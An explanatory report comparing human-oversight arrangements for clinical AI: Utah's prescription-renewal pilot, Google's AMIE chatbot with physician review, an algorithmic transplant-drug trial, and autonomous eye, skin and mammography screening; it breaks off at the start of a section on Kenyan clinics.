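About three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measures of it for later phases. It had heard favourable comments about the service's languages, its round-the-clock availability and how thoroughly it took medical histories. In the September figures, more than 1,700 requests did not end in a renewal by the AI. The service still improved access if most of those patients quickly got their drug from a Doctronic doctor, but if they gave up, it helped far fewer people than the number of requests suggests.

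The pilot has no randomly assigned comparison group, so better counts would still leave some doubt. People who choose to renew through a chatbot may be younger or healthier than other patients, or may have more trouble reaching a doctor. The office acknowledges that it doesn't know how this selection affects the results. A trial could measure outcomes instead of agreement by offering the service to a random half of eligible patients, then comparing missed doses, blood pressure and hospital visits between the two halves.

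### Divided responsibility

One named prescriber is responsible for an ordinary renewal, but Jaiswal and colleagues counted five parties who might share responsibility for an automated one: the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state office, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Each could blame another, and the physician's share would be especially hard to define in Phase Three, because the physician might never have seen the disputed renewal.

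The contract preserves an injured patient's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The terms also require individual arbitration, according to Jaiswal and colleagues.

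Another clause in the state's contract may make a claim harder to prove, because it releases the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log the AI's decisions, and the state can ask for reports, but a log the company holds is less useful to patients or their next doctors than a record they can read.

The company says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, said courts had not yet worked out who is liable in such cases, "mostly because they have not been asked to". She considered most of the drugs low-risk and worried more about scope creep, in which approval for one modest use of AI quickly leads to much broader uses.

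### The October expansion

Utah added three pilots in October 2026. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as the companies with pilots. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. If their involvement gives the AI access to patients' existing records, it could ease one problem with Doctronic's design.

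Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's contract allows. Its AI writes a patient's first prescription, so it must diagnose the condition and choose the drug. Respondents to *The Clinician's Veto* were especially reluctant to give up that step. For now, doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The service has three stages of physician review and starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

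The expansion came while the state was still checking Doctronic's figures, and before Doctronic's AI had been shown to renew prescriptions safely without prior review. Mello had warned about something close to this, although acne is usually less dangerous than many of the conditions on Doctronic's list. Utah has also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). They could fill the largest gaps in the Doctronic data by tracing what happened to every request, comparing the AI's decisions with full medical records, and following patients long enough to find harms that nobody reported to the company.

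## Approval and veto: a diagnostic chatbot and a transplant drug

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, physicians had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but the published figures don't show whether their objections were right. Google researchers tried the same arrangement on diagnosis, a harder task, and had independent doctors rate the AI's drafts before and after a physician edited them. A hospital in Tianjin, China, instead gave its doctors a veto over an algorithm that prescribed a drug to transplant patients.

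### How AMIE withholds its advice

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a Google research chatbot that interviews patients by text and works out what might be wrong with them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarded version that may ask questions but may not give individual medical advice. Individual advice means a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes suited to that patient. The restriction follows from the rules that make a licensed professional accountable for such decisions.

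The guarded AI first takes a history until it has enough information for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. It then asks questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and takes any last questions. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. In a test on past conversations, this checker agreed with medical students' labels 96% of the time. Three students labelling the same conversations agreed on only about 80% of the replies, so the line between information and advice is unclear.

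In one test conversation, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with a burning pain in her stomach. When the AI asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. She then asked whether she might have cancer. The AI said it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review the conversation, so a real patient would have had to wait for an answer. The physician-edited note listed a peptic ulcer first and stomach cancer as a less likely cause, and called for an urgent endoscopy.

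After each conversation, the AI writes a note in doctors' standard format, covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician thus approves the AI's work before anyone acts on it, and Vedadi and colleagues place this arrangement at Level I on the American Medical Association's scale.

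The physician can do the review hours after the conversation, whereas some other chatbots need a doctor on hand while the patient is typing. With Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, for example, a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply.

### Sixty simulated cases

In the trial, actors played each of 60 written cases three times: once with the guarded AI, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 physicians were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years' experience. The other group had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. All 40 clinicians worked under the AI's restrictions, so they took the history by text, gave no advice, and wrote a note and a draft message.

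Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed the drafts without knowing who or what had written them. A separate panel of physicians rated the results.

| Measure | Guarded AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
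| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The guarded AI also asked about 64% of the warning signs on each case's checklist, while the two groups of clinicians averaged 40% and 52%. Its treatment plans were much weaker than its diagnoses. They included only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, though this was slightly more than the clinicians' plans included.

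The accuracy of the diagnoses and plans was scored by an AI grader running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that powers the guarded AI, so the grader could have favoured answers that resembled its own. However, the human panel also preferred the AI's diagnoses, so the ranking doesn't depend on the grader alone.

### What the physicians' edits changed

The reviewing physicians thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important edit. They changed the plan most often, commonly by adding a test or advising more urgent care. They also corrected details that the AI had invented or left out. In one case, the AI missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The clinicians made errors of this kind about as often as the AI did.

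The independent panel judged that the edits improved the AI's diagnoses in only four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Edits improved 12 of the physicians' diagnoses and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Edits to the AI's plans tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but worsen the choice of tests. Overall, the panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or plans.

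These results fit the earlier calculation, in which the same reviewer helps a weak source of proposals and harms a strong one. But chance could produce part of the pattern. A draft that happens to get an unusually high rating tends to get a lower one the second time, even if the edits made no difference. The AI had more of the highly rated drafts.

The panel approved of the reviewers' final decisions in only half of the AI's cases. In another 43.3%, it thought the reviewer had not edited the message properly, and in the remaining 6.7% it thought there was too little information to send one. Some of this may be disagreement about what a note is for, since reviewers said they often edited for billing or for the patient's next doctor, and the panel may have had other readers in mind. Catching a rare but dangerous mistake would also do little to raise the ratings. The trial is therefore good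 evidence that routine editing did not improve the typical draft, but much weaker evidence that a hospital could safely do without it.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a case from the guarded AI than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. The saving in an ordinary clinic could be smaller, because this estimate compares separate studies and typed consultations may take longer than spoken ones. Physicians reviewed the clinicians' drafts slightly faster than the AI's, probably because the AI wrote longer notes.

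The researchers later interviewed seven of the reviewers, who described the editing as mentally demanding. They also wanted choices such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance, in addition to sending the message or requesting a follow-up.

### Why the trial may understate the clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues built the workflow around the AI's abilities and caution against reading the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice. The clinicians had no training in the workflow, couldn't see or examine the patient, and had to type everything.

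The ban on advice may have been particularly hard on the physicians. Medical schools often teach students to form and test diagnoses as they take a history, and physicians in independent practice are used to telling patients what they think. One physician in the trial told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that blood tests were on the way before any reviewer had approved them. Holding back such remarks may also have disrupted the physicians' reasoning, though the trial did not test this.

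Some of the measures also favored the AI. A good doctor would not ask about every warning sign on a checklist. Busy clinicians learn to write short notes, whereas a longer note takes the AI almost no extra time. The clinicians had no AI to help with paperwork, although many doctors now use it for that.

The trial had no group of experienced doctors seeing patients in the usual way, so it can't show whether the guarded AI and its reviewer would do better than ordinary care. All the reviewers were physicians. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants wrote better drafts than the early-career physicians on most measures, but the trial did not test whether they could review drafts as well as physicians.

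### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center then tried AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike the guarded version, this one told patients which conditions they might have, with a disclaimer, and suggested that they discuss these with their clinician.

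A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the AI's statements could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. Afterwards the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they made comments to three patients. One supervisor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected the AI's claim that a past operation was still to come.

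No stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the same calculation as for Utah's renewals. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study therefore couldn't test whether the AI would recognise a patient who needed to go straight to hospital.

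Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen the AI's output read each patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on the AI's list in 90% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and first in 56%.

Other physicians compared the AI's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who had seen the patients, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate or safe the plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

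The clinicians had more information than the AI, because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and the AI's transcript. But the transcript may have influenced the diagnoses used to score the AI, which would have worked in its favour. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, without a confirming diagnostic test. The AI also did well in the 46 cases with a confirming test, though slightly less well than in the rest.

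The AI in the study produced a treatment plan for each patient, but the researchers kept it from both the patient and the clinician. Nobody approved or rejected the plans, so the study did not test approval before action. The clinicians made their own decisions, with the AI's list of diagnoses as advice. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to read the AI's material before the visit. In 57% of the other 44, they reported that it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

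AMIE grew more confident as each conversation went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was correct. This is a problem for the calibrated escalation that most prescribers in *The Clinician's Veto* required, because a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed many of AMIE's mistakes.

### A drug to prevent graft-versus-host disease

After a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body, a condition called graft-versus-host disease. Its acute form commonly damages the skin, gut and liver. Doctors grade the acute form from I to IV and treat it first with steroids. If steroids fail, only 5–30% of patients survive, according to *Development and Validation of a Cytokine‐Based Predictive Model for Acute GvHD*. Preventive drugs can help, but they also suppress the immune system, so doctors have a reason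 to save the stronger ones for patients at higher risk.

Doctors at the Institute of Hematology and Blood Diseases Hospital in Tianjin developed an algorithm called daGOAT to estimate that risk. *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (2022) gives the formula for a patient's score on day t, which in simplified form is:

φ(t) = ρ(z) + Σ θₖ(xₖ(τ), τ)

The first term, ρ(z), is the risk from facts known around the time of the transplant. The sum adds a contribution from each later reading, where xₖ(τ) is the value of measurement k on day τ. The sum includes only readings from the last 14 days, and the score estimates the risk of severe disease over the next 14 days. On day 20, for example, the algorithm uses readings from days 7 to 20 to estimate the risk for days 21 to 34. The contribution θₖ also depends on the day because the immune system is recovering,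 so the same result can mean something different a week later.

In a trial published in Nature Communications in 2025, Junren Chen and colleagues tested using this score to prescribe ruxolitinib, a drug that dampens the immune response. Syfrah (2022), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists 115 participants, all over 16 and with imperfectly matched donors. The rule assigned high-risk patients 5 mg twice a day and moderate-risk patients 2.5 mg twice a day, until at least day 60 after the transplant. Low-risk patients had only the usual preventive treatment.

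The protocol left some decisions to the doctors. If a patient's count of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection, fell very low, doctors could halve the dose or stop the drug until the count recovered. Such a change would depart from the algorithm's dose but follow the protocol, so counting every changed prescription as a disagreement would overstate how often doctors disagreed with the AI.

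### What the doctors' agreement shows

Doctors and patients could both change or refuse the AI's prescription. *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026), written by two of the trial's authors, reports that most doctors and patients agreed to let the AI prescribe, but gives no figure. If "agreed" means that a doctor had to accept each prescription first, the arrangement was closer to approval before action than to a veto, even though the trial's title calls the AI "autonomous".

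Chen and Gale also give a reason to doubt that a doctor could check the prescription thoroughly. The AI monitored more than 140 changing measurements, so a single score could draw on nearly 2,000 readings over 14 days. They argue that nobody can consciously weigh so many variables. In an earlier study of breast cancer treatment, specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient before giving an opinion, but their recommendations depended on only three or four.

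Yet they also say that doctors must ratify AI recommendations and that complex decisions require doctors competent to evaluate them. A doctor can't recalculate the risk score, but can notice something it leaves out or weighs badly, such as a new infection or a patient's unwillingness to accept the side effects. The veto is most useful for problems like these and offers little protection against an error in the score itself.

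They conclude that only skilled physicians can safely use the most sophisticated AI. Acting on this conclusion would reserve the best tools for specialists, so it could serve their status as well as patients' safety. The trial can't show whether the conclusion is right, because it took place at a specialist hospital and did not compare experts with less experienced doctors.

The trial's main outcome was the share of patients who developed severe disease within 100 days. This is an outcome measure, whereas most of the AMIE results are process measures. However, the trial had only one group, all treated under the algorithm, so a low rate of severe disease could be due to the algorithm, to ruxolitinib or to the hospital's other care. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis*, a meta-analysis, found that about 2.9% of patients who took the drug as prevention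 developed severe acute disease. This low rate suggests that the drug might work well without an algorithm to choose who gets it, although the patients in those studies may have differed from the ones in Tianjin.

According to Syfrah, a larger trial will use the algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk to decide who receives ruxolitinib in one group, while a control group receives standard prevention without additional drugs. This can show whether the algorithm and the drug together help patients. To isolate the algorithm's contribution, the researchers would also need a group in which doctors decided who got ruxolitinib, or one in which every patient got it.

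### What each arrangement asks of the doctor

Approval before action requires a doctor to read every case, including the many where the draft is already good. If the doctor is busy, the patient waits. That may be acceptable for a message about mild heartburn, but the woman with coffee-ground vomit needed a quick answer.

A veto takes less of the doctor's time than approval does, but the doctor has to notice the exceptional case and act before the patient takes the drug. A doctor who never looked at a prescription appears to have agreed with it, so hospitals that rely on a veto should record whether anyone looked at each prescription, as well as how many the doctors changed.

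Neither the AMIE trial nor the daGOAT trial shows whether the human check made patients healthier. The AMIE trial came closer because it compared the same drafts before and after editing, but its patients were actors, so a mistake could not harm them. The daGOAT trial had real patients but no group in which doctors were unable to veto the AI's prescriptions. Even with a full record of the vetoes, we would learn little about whether they helped. If doctors had overruled the AI for 5% of the 115 patients, that would be about six people, and nobody could know how they would have done on the dose the AI chose.

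## Screening images for eye disease, skin cancer and breast cancer

Software that reads medical images is easier to check than software that prescribes drugs or interviews patients. It answers one narrow question about an image, and a biopsy or an expert reading can later show whether the answer was right. Regulators have therefore had better evidence for deciding whether a clinician must also read the image. An American test for diabetic eye disease and a British system for skin lesions both clear some patients before any specialist sees their images. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists still made the decision about every woman, but AI determined how many of them read each scan.

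### A diabetic eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye, which can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as guidelines recommend. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR, an AI test for the condition that primary care offices can run. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Digital Diagnostics now sells the test as LumineticsCore.

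A staff member photographs each retina twice. One algorithm checks the pictures within seconds and prompts the staff member to retake them if they are blurred, badly exposed or show the wrong area. A second algorithm looks for signs that eye doctors use, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single result. This takes less than 30 seconds, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* page. Patients with more than mild retinopathy should then see an eye specialist, and the rest should be tested again in a year.

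Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and his colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices. The staff who took the photographs had four hours' training. A specialist centre in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images to establish who had the disease. The researchers had complete results for 819 patients.

| AI's result | Patients with more than mild retinopathy | Patients with mild or no retinopathy |
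|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without it who test negative, was 90.7%. Both figures come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

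In ordinary use, no specialist reviews images from patients the AI clears. In the trial it cleared 581 people, of whom 25 (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. Only one of the 25 had sight-threatening disease visible on the Wisconsin photographs. When the researchers also used a scan that measures swelling in the retina, they found the AI had missed four of 51 sight-threatening cases. Yearly testing would provide another chance to catch the milder cases, if the patients came back.

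Ophthalmologists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which they detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. Those doctors saw different patients, so their results can't be compared directly with the AI's. A nearly identical version of the AI did better in a laboratory test, detecting 97% of cases. The researchers attribute the lower figure in clinics partly to less skilled photography and partly to the Wisconsin images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the AI analysed.

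The best later evidence concerns whether patients get tested at all. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100%. This is a large practical benefit, although high completion is to be expected when the test takes place during a clinic visit. Completion is still a process measure, because an examination can save sight only if patients with a positive result then see a specialist and get treatment. The FDA's original authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over.

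LumineticsCore now has two competitors with FDA clearance, EyeArt and Aeye-DS, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. EyeArt detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in a study of 30,405 screening episodes in England. Digital Diagnostics, which makes LumineticsCore, says more than 1,000 clinics use the test, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

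### Discharging patients with suspected skin cancer

Diabetic eye screening reaches too few people, whereas dermatologists in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) have more patients than they can see promptly. They receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of these urgent cases turn out to be cancer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, gives these figures in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), its guidance on a system called DERM.

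DERM, software made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions after a family doctor makes an urgent referral. Trained staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the software sorts it into one of seven categories, ranging from melanoma to benign. If a lesion has features of more than one category, the software assigns the most serious. Patients with a benign result can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image. They get a letter advising them to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. An NHS dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer and decides what to do.

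About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM. It can't assess lesions under hair or nails, on the palms or soles, or on mucous membranes, and it is only for adults.

NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), opposed using DERM in the NHS outside research until more studies were done. After appeals, a panel decided that NICE's committee had not followed its own framework for early assessments. The committee had already accepted that DERM would not miss more cancers than dermatologists and that the risks could be managed. The panel held that, under the framework, those findings should have led to a recommendation. The final guidance therefore allows the NHS to use DERM for three years from May 2025 while the company collects more evidence.

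The guidance requires regular monitoring of DERM's accuracy, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company fails to collect the evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It also suggests that hospitals begin with a "second read", in which a clinician checks DERM's result, and move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the system works locally.

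For people with black or brown skin, the second read must continue for all three years. One of the two main studies included no patients with black skin, and in the other they made up only 1%. Skin Analytics' own data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but the numbers were small. It makes sense to keep a clinician involved where evidence is limited, but the second read may protect these patients less than it protects others. The company told NICE that clinicians are less accurate at assessing darker skin, so the reviewer and the software could make errors on the same cases.

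### How many skin cancers DERM misses

Between 2020 and 2023, DERM detected 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas in the company's NHS data. NICE also considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* provides a third comparison, covering the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital in north-west England.

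| Comparison | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging images remotely | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Dermatologists in person, north-west England | 95.3% | 88.5% | – | – |

Neither of the first two studies tested whether DERM was equivalent to a dermatologist. In the remote comparison, DERM's sensitivity had a 95% confidence interval of 84.7% to 98.1%. The committee concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, which is weaker than evidence that it is equally good. In the second study, DERM cleared far fewer harmless lesions than the dermatologists did, so it would have sent many more people for further assessment. The hospital study found a similar pattern, in which DERM had higher sensitivity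 but more of the lesions it flagged were false alarms.

Skin Analytics now says that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and correctly rules out cancer 99.5% of the time, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*. The second figure presumably means that 99.5% of the people it clears do not have cancer. That is less impressive than it sounds, because 94% of all people referred urgently do not have cancer.

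The benefit of a second read also depends on how rare cancer is. Suppose 10,000 urgent referrals include 600 cancers, and DERM clears 3,000 people, in line with NHS England's estimate of about 30%. At 95% sensitivity, it would clear 30 people who have cancer. NICE cites an estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity to about 98%, which would catch 18 of those 30. But at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40–50% of DERM's discharges. At that rate, they would keep 1,200 to 1,500 people on the urgent pathway, or about 67 to 83 for each extra cancer found.

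The second read results in far fewer correct decisions overall. It is still worthwhile if missing a cancer is roughly 80 times as harmful as an unnecessary further assessment, which is plausible for melanoma but less so for a slow-growing cancer. The second read would also take much of the dermatologists' time that DERM is supposed to save.

Dropping the second read makes DERM's mistakes harder to count. In its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022), Skin Analytics explained that its sensitivity figures drew on cases in which a dermatologist had overturned a discharge. Without a second reader, a missed cancer comes to light only if the patient returns or someone compares the list of discharged patients with later cancer diagnoses. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests the national cancer registry as a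 possible data source. Researchers also need to know how delayed diagnosis affects these patients. An evaluation published by NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research partnership, concluded that DERM was accurate and safe but had limited data on the effects of missed cancers.

### How dermatologists and patients responded

The British Association of Dermatologists accepts that diagnostic AI could improve care, but insists that introducing it must not worsen existing pressures or inequalities. The association had earlier written a letter about using AI for urgent referrals. In its second reply, *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), the company Skin Analytics stressed the drawbacks of leaving things as they were. In one quarter, 17,454 patients, or 11% of urgent skin cancer referrals, had waited more than four weeks for a first assessment.

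Clinical experts who advised NICE objected that DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion. Even if DERM were more accurate, a patient with a painful inflammatory condition might move from the urgent queue to the slower one without a diagnosis, when a dermatologist could often have diagnosed and treated the condition at the first appointment.

In interviews with 18 health professionals at four NHS trusts, staff who had worked with DERM found a second read reassuring but accepted that it could eventually end if the data supported autonomous use, as one would expect if their main concern was safety. Some patients were more reluctant. Many wanted a face-to-face appointment as well, and the lay members of NICE's committee also preferred one, so professional interest alone can't explain the demand for a human check.

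The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a study in which more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public chose between hypothetical AI tools for detecting skin cancer in primary care. The tools differed in accuracy, cost and other features. Every group cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and GPs gave this even more weight than the others did. GPs may be more aware of how dangerous a missed cancer is, or more worried about blame. Participants also preferred tools that clinicians use in a surgery to ones that patients use alone at home.

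DERM's effect on waiting times has been disappointing so far. Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world effectiveness of artificial-intelligence-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, examined public data from 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Clearing a third of referrals won't necessarily speed up the rest if demand is rising or biopsies are the bottleneck.

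The NHS is expanding its use of DERM anyway, with a three-year rollout that began in autumn 2026 across all 18 trusts in South East England, which serve about nine million people. Another 25 trusts were already using DERM, and the company says the system has assessed more than 250,000 patients. In March 2026, NICE kept its recommendations but stopped requiring a comparison between DERM and remote dermatologists for its next decision. It still requires data on workload and on accuracy in people with black or brown skin.

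### Why specialists could step back

The eye test and DERM act alone only when they clear a patient. Specialists see everyone the software flags, so a false alarm usually leads to an extra appointment and some worry, but not directly to treatment. Utah's renewals carry the opposite risk, because an autonomous AI would send out a drug. Referral is also the safe choice when the software can't give an answer. In the eye trial, 33 patients' photographs were too poor for the AI to read, and clearing those patients would have missed ten who had more than mild retinopathy.

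Each system also performs a task for which the image contains most of the relevant information, whereas a prescription renewal may depend on a kidney test or a pregnancy missing from the AI's data. But a system with a narrow task can miss things that a specialist would notice. The eye test did not flag six of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues had not designed the trial to measure this, but a patient could easily mistake a negative result for a complete eye examination. A dermatologist might likewise find a second lesion elsewhere on the body, though the experts who advised NICE said that staff shortages made full skin examinations impractical.

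Regulators can use known error rates to decide how much risk to accept, but someone still has to take responsibility for the errors. LumineticsCore's manufacturer assumes liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". One English GP interviewed about prescribing had made manufacturer liability a condition. Skin Analytics must supply evidence and could lose NICE's recommendation, but that commercial penalty would not compensate a patient whose cancer DERM missed.

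These systems also posed little threat to specialists' work. Abràmoff says in Digital Diagnostics' *Can AI Close the Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Gap?* that such systems belong "where the eye specialist cannot be". Through the eye test, specialists receive patients they might otherwise never have seen. DERM takes cases away from dermatologists, but the NHS in England had 159 unfilled full-time dermatologist posts in 2021. The relatively mild resistance to both systems is therefore weak evidence of how doctors would react if AI took over work they wanted to keep.

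### One radiologist or two in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to reading with AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI sent riskier scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Radiologists still decided whether a woman needed further tests.

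The full results appeared in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

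An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that seemed clear. The interval cancer rate is closer to an outcome measure than accuracy is, because it counts cancers that screening failed to catch in time. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI than with double reading, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial met its aim of showing that reading with AI was not worse by more than a set margin.

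Sensitivity was higher with AI regardless of age or breast density. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics.

The rates work out to roughly 340 cancers found by screening in the AI group and 260 in the other, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Screening with AI found about 80 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, and some might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up would be needed to show whether finding them early saves lives.

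Interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, ecancer reported in January 2026. If that figure counts individual readings, about 88 of every 100 scans had only one reader. The AI had authority over staffing, since it could remove the second reader without a radiologist's approval, but it could not clear a woman by itself.

MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists who use AI this way can do at least as well as two radiologists without it, with much less work. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, made a similarly limited claim, that radiologists supported by AI can "safely and efficiently" increase sensitivity. A lone reader might look less carefully at a scan that the AI has scored as low-risk, a form of automation bias, but the trial's results already include any harm from that.

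At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it can't show whether that last reader is still necessary. Researchers could make a first estimate from the scans that the AI sent to a single radiologist, by counting the cancers that the radiologist found but the AI had failed to mark. A direct test would need a group of women whose low-risk scans no radiologist read, with enough follow-up to count the interval cancers.

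## AI warnings in Kenyan clinics where the clinician decides

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician makes every decision. This advice-only arrangement leaves clinicians the most authority. Two large studies have compared Penda's clinicians with and without the tool.

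Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review every AI output would therefore exclude AI Consult from these visits, even though a licensed clinician is in charge of them.

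### How the warnings work

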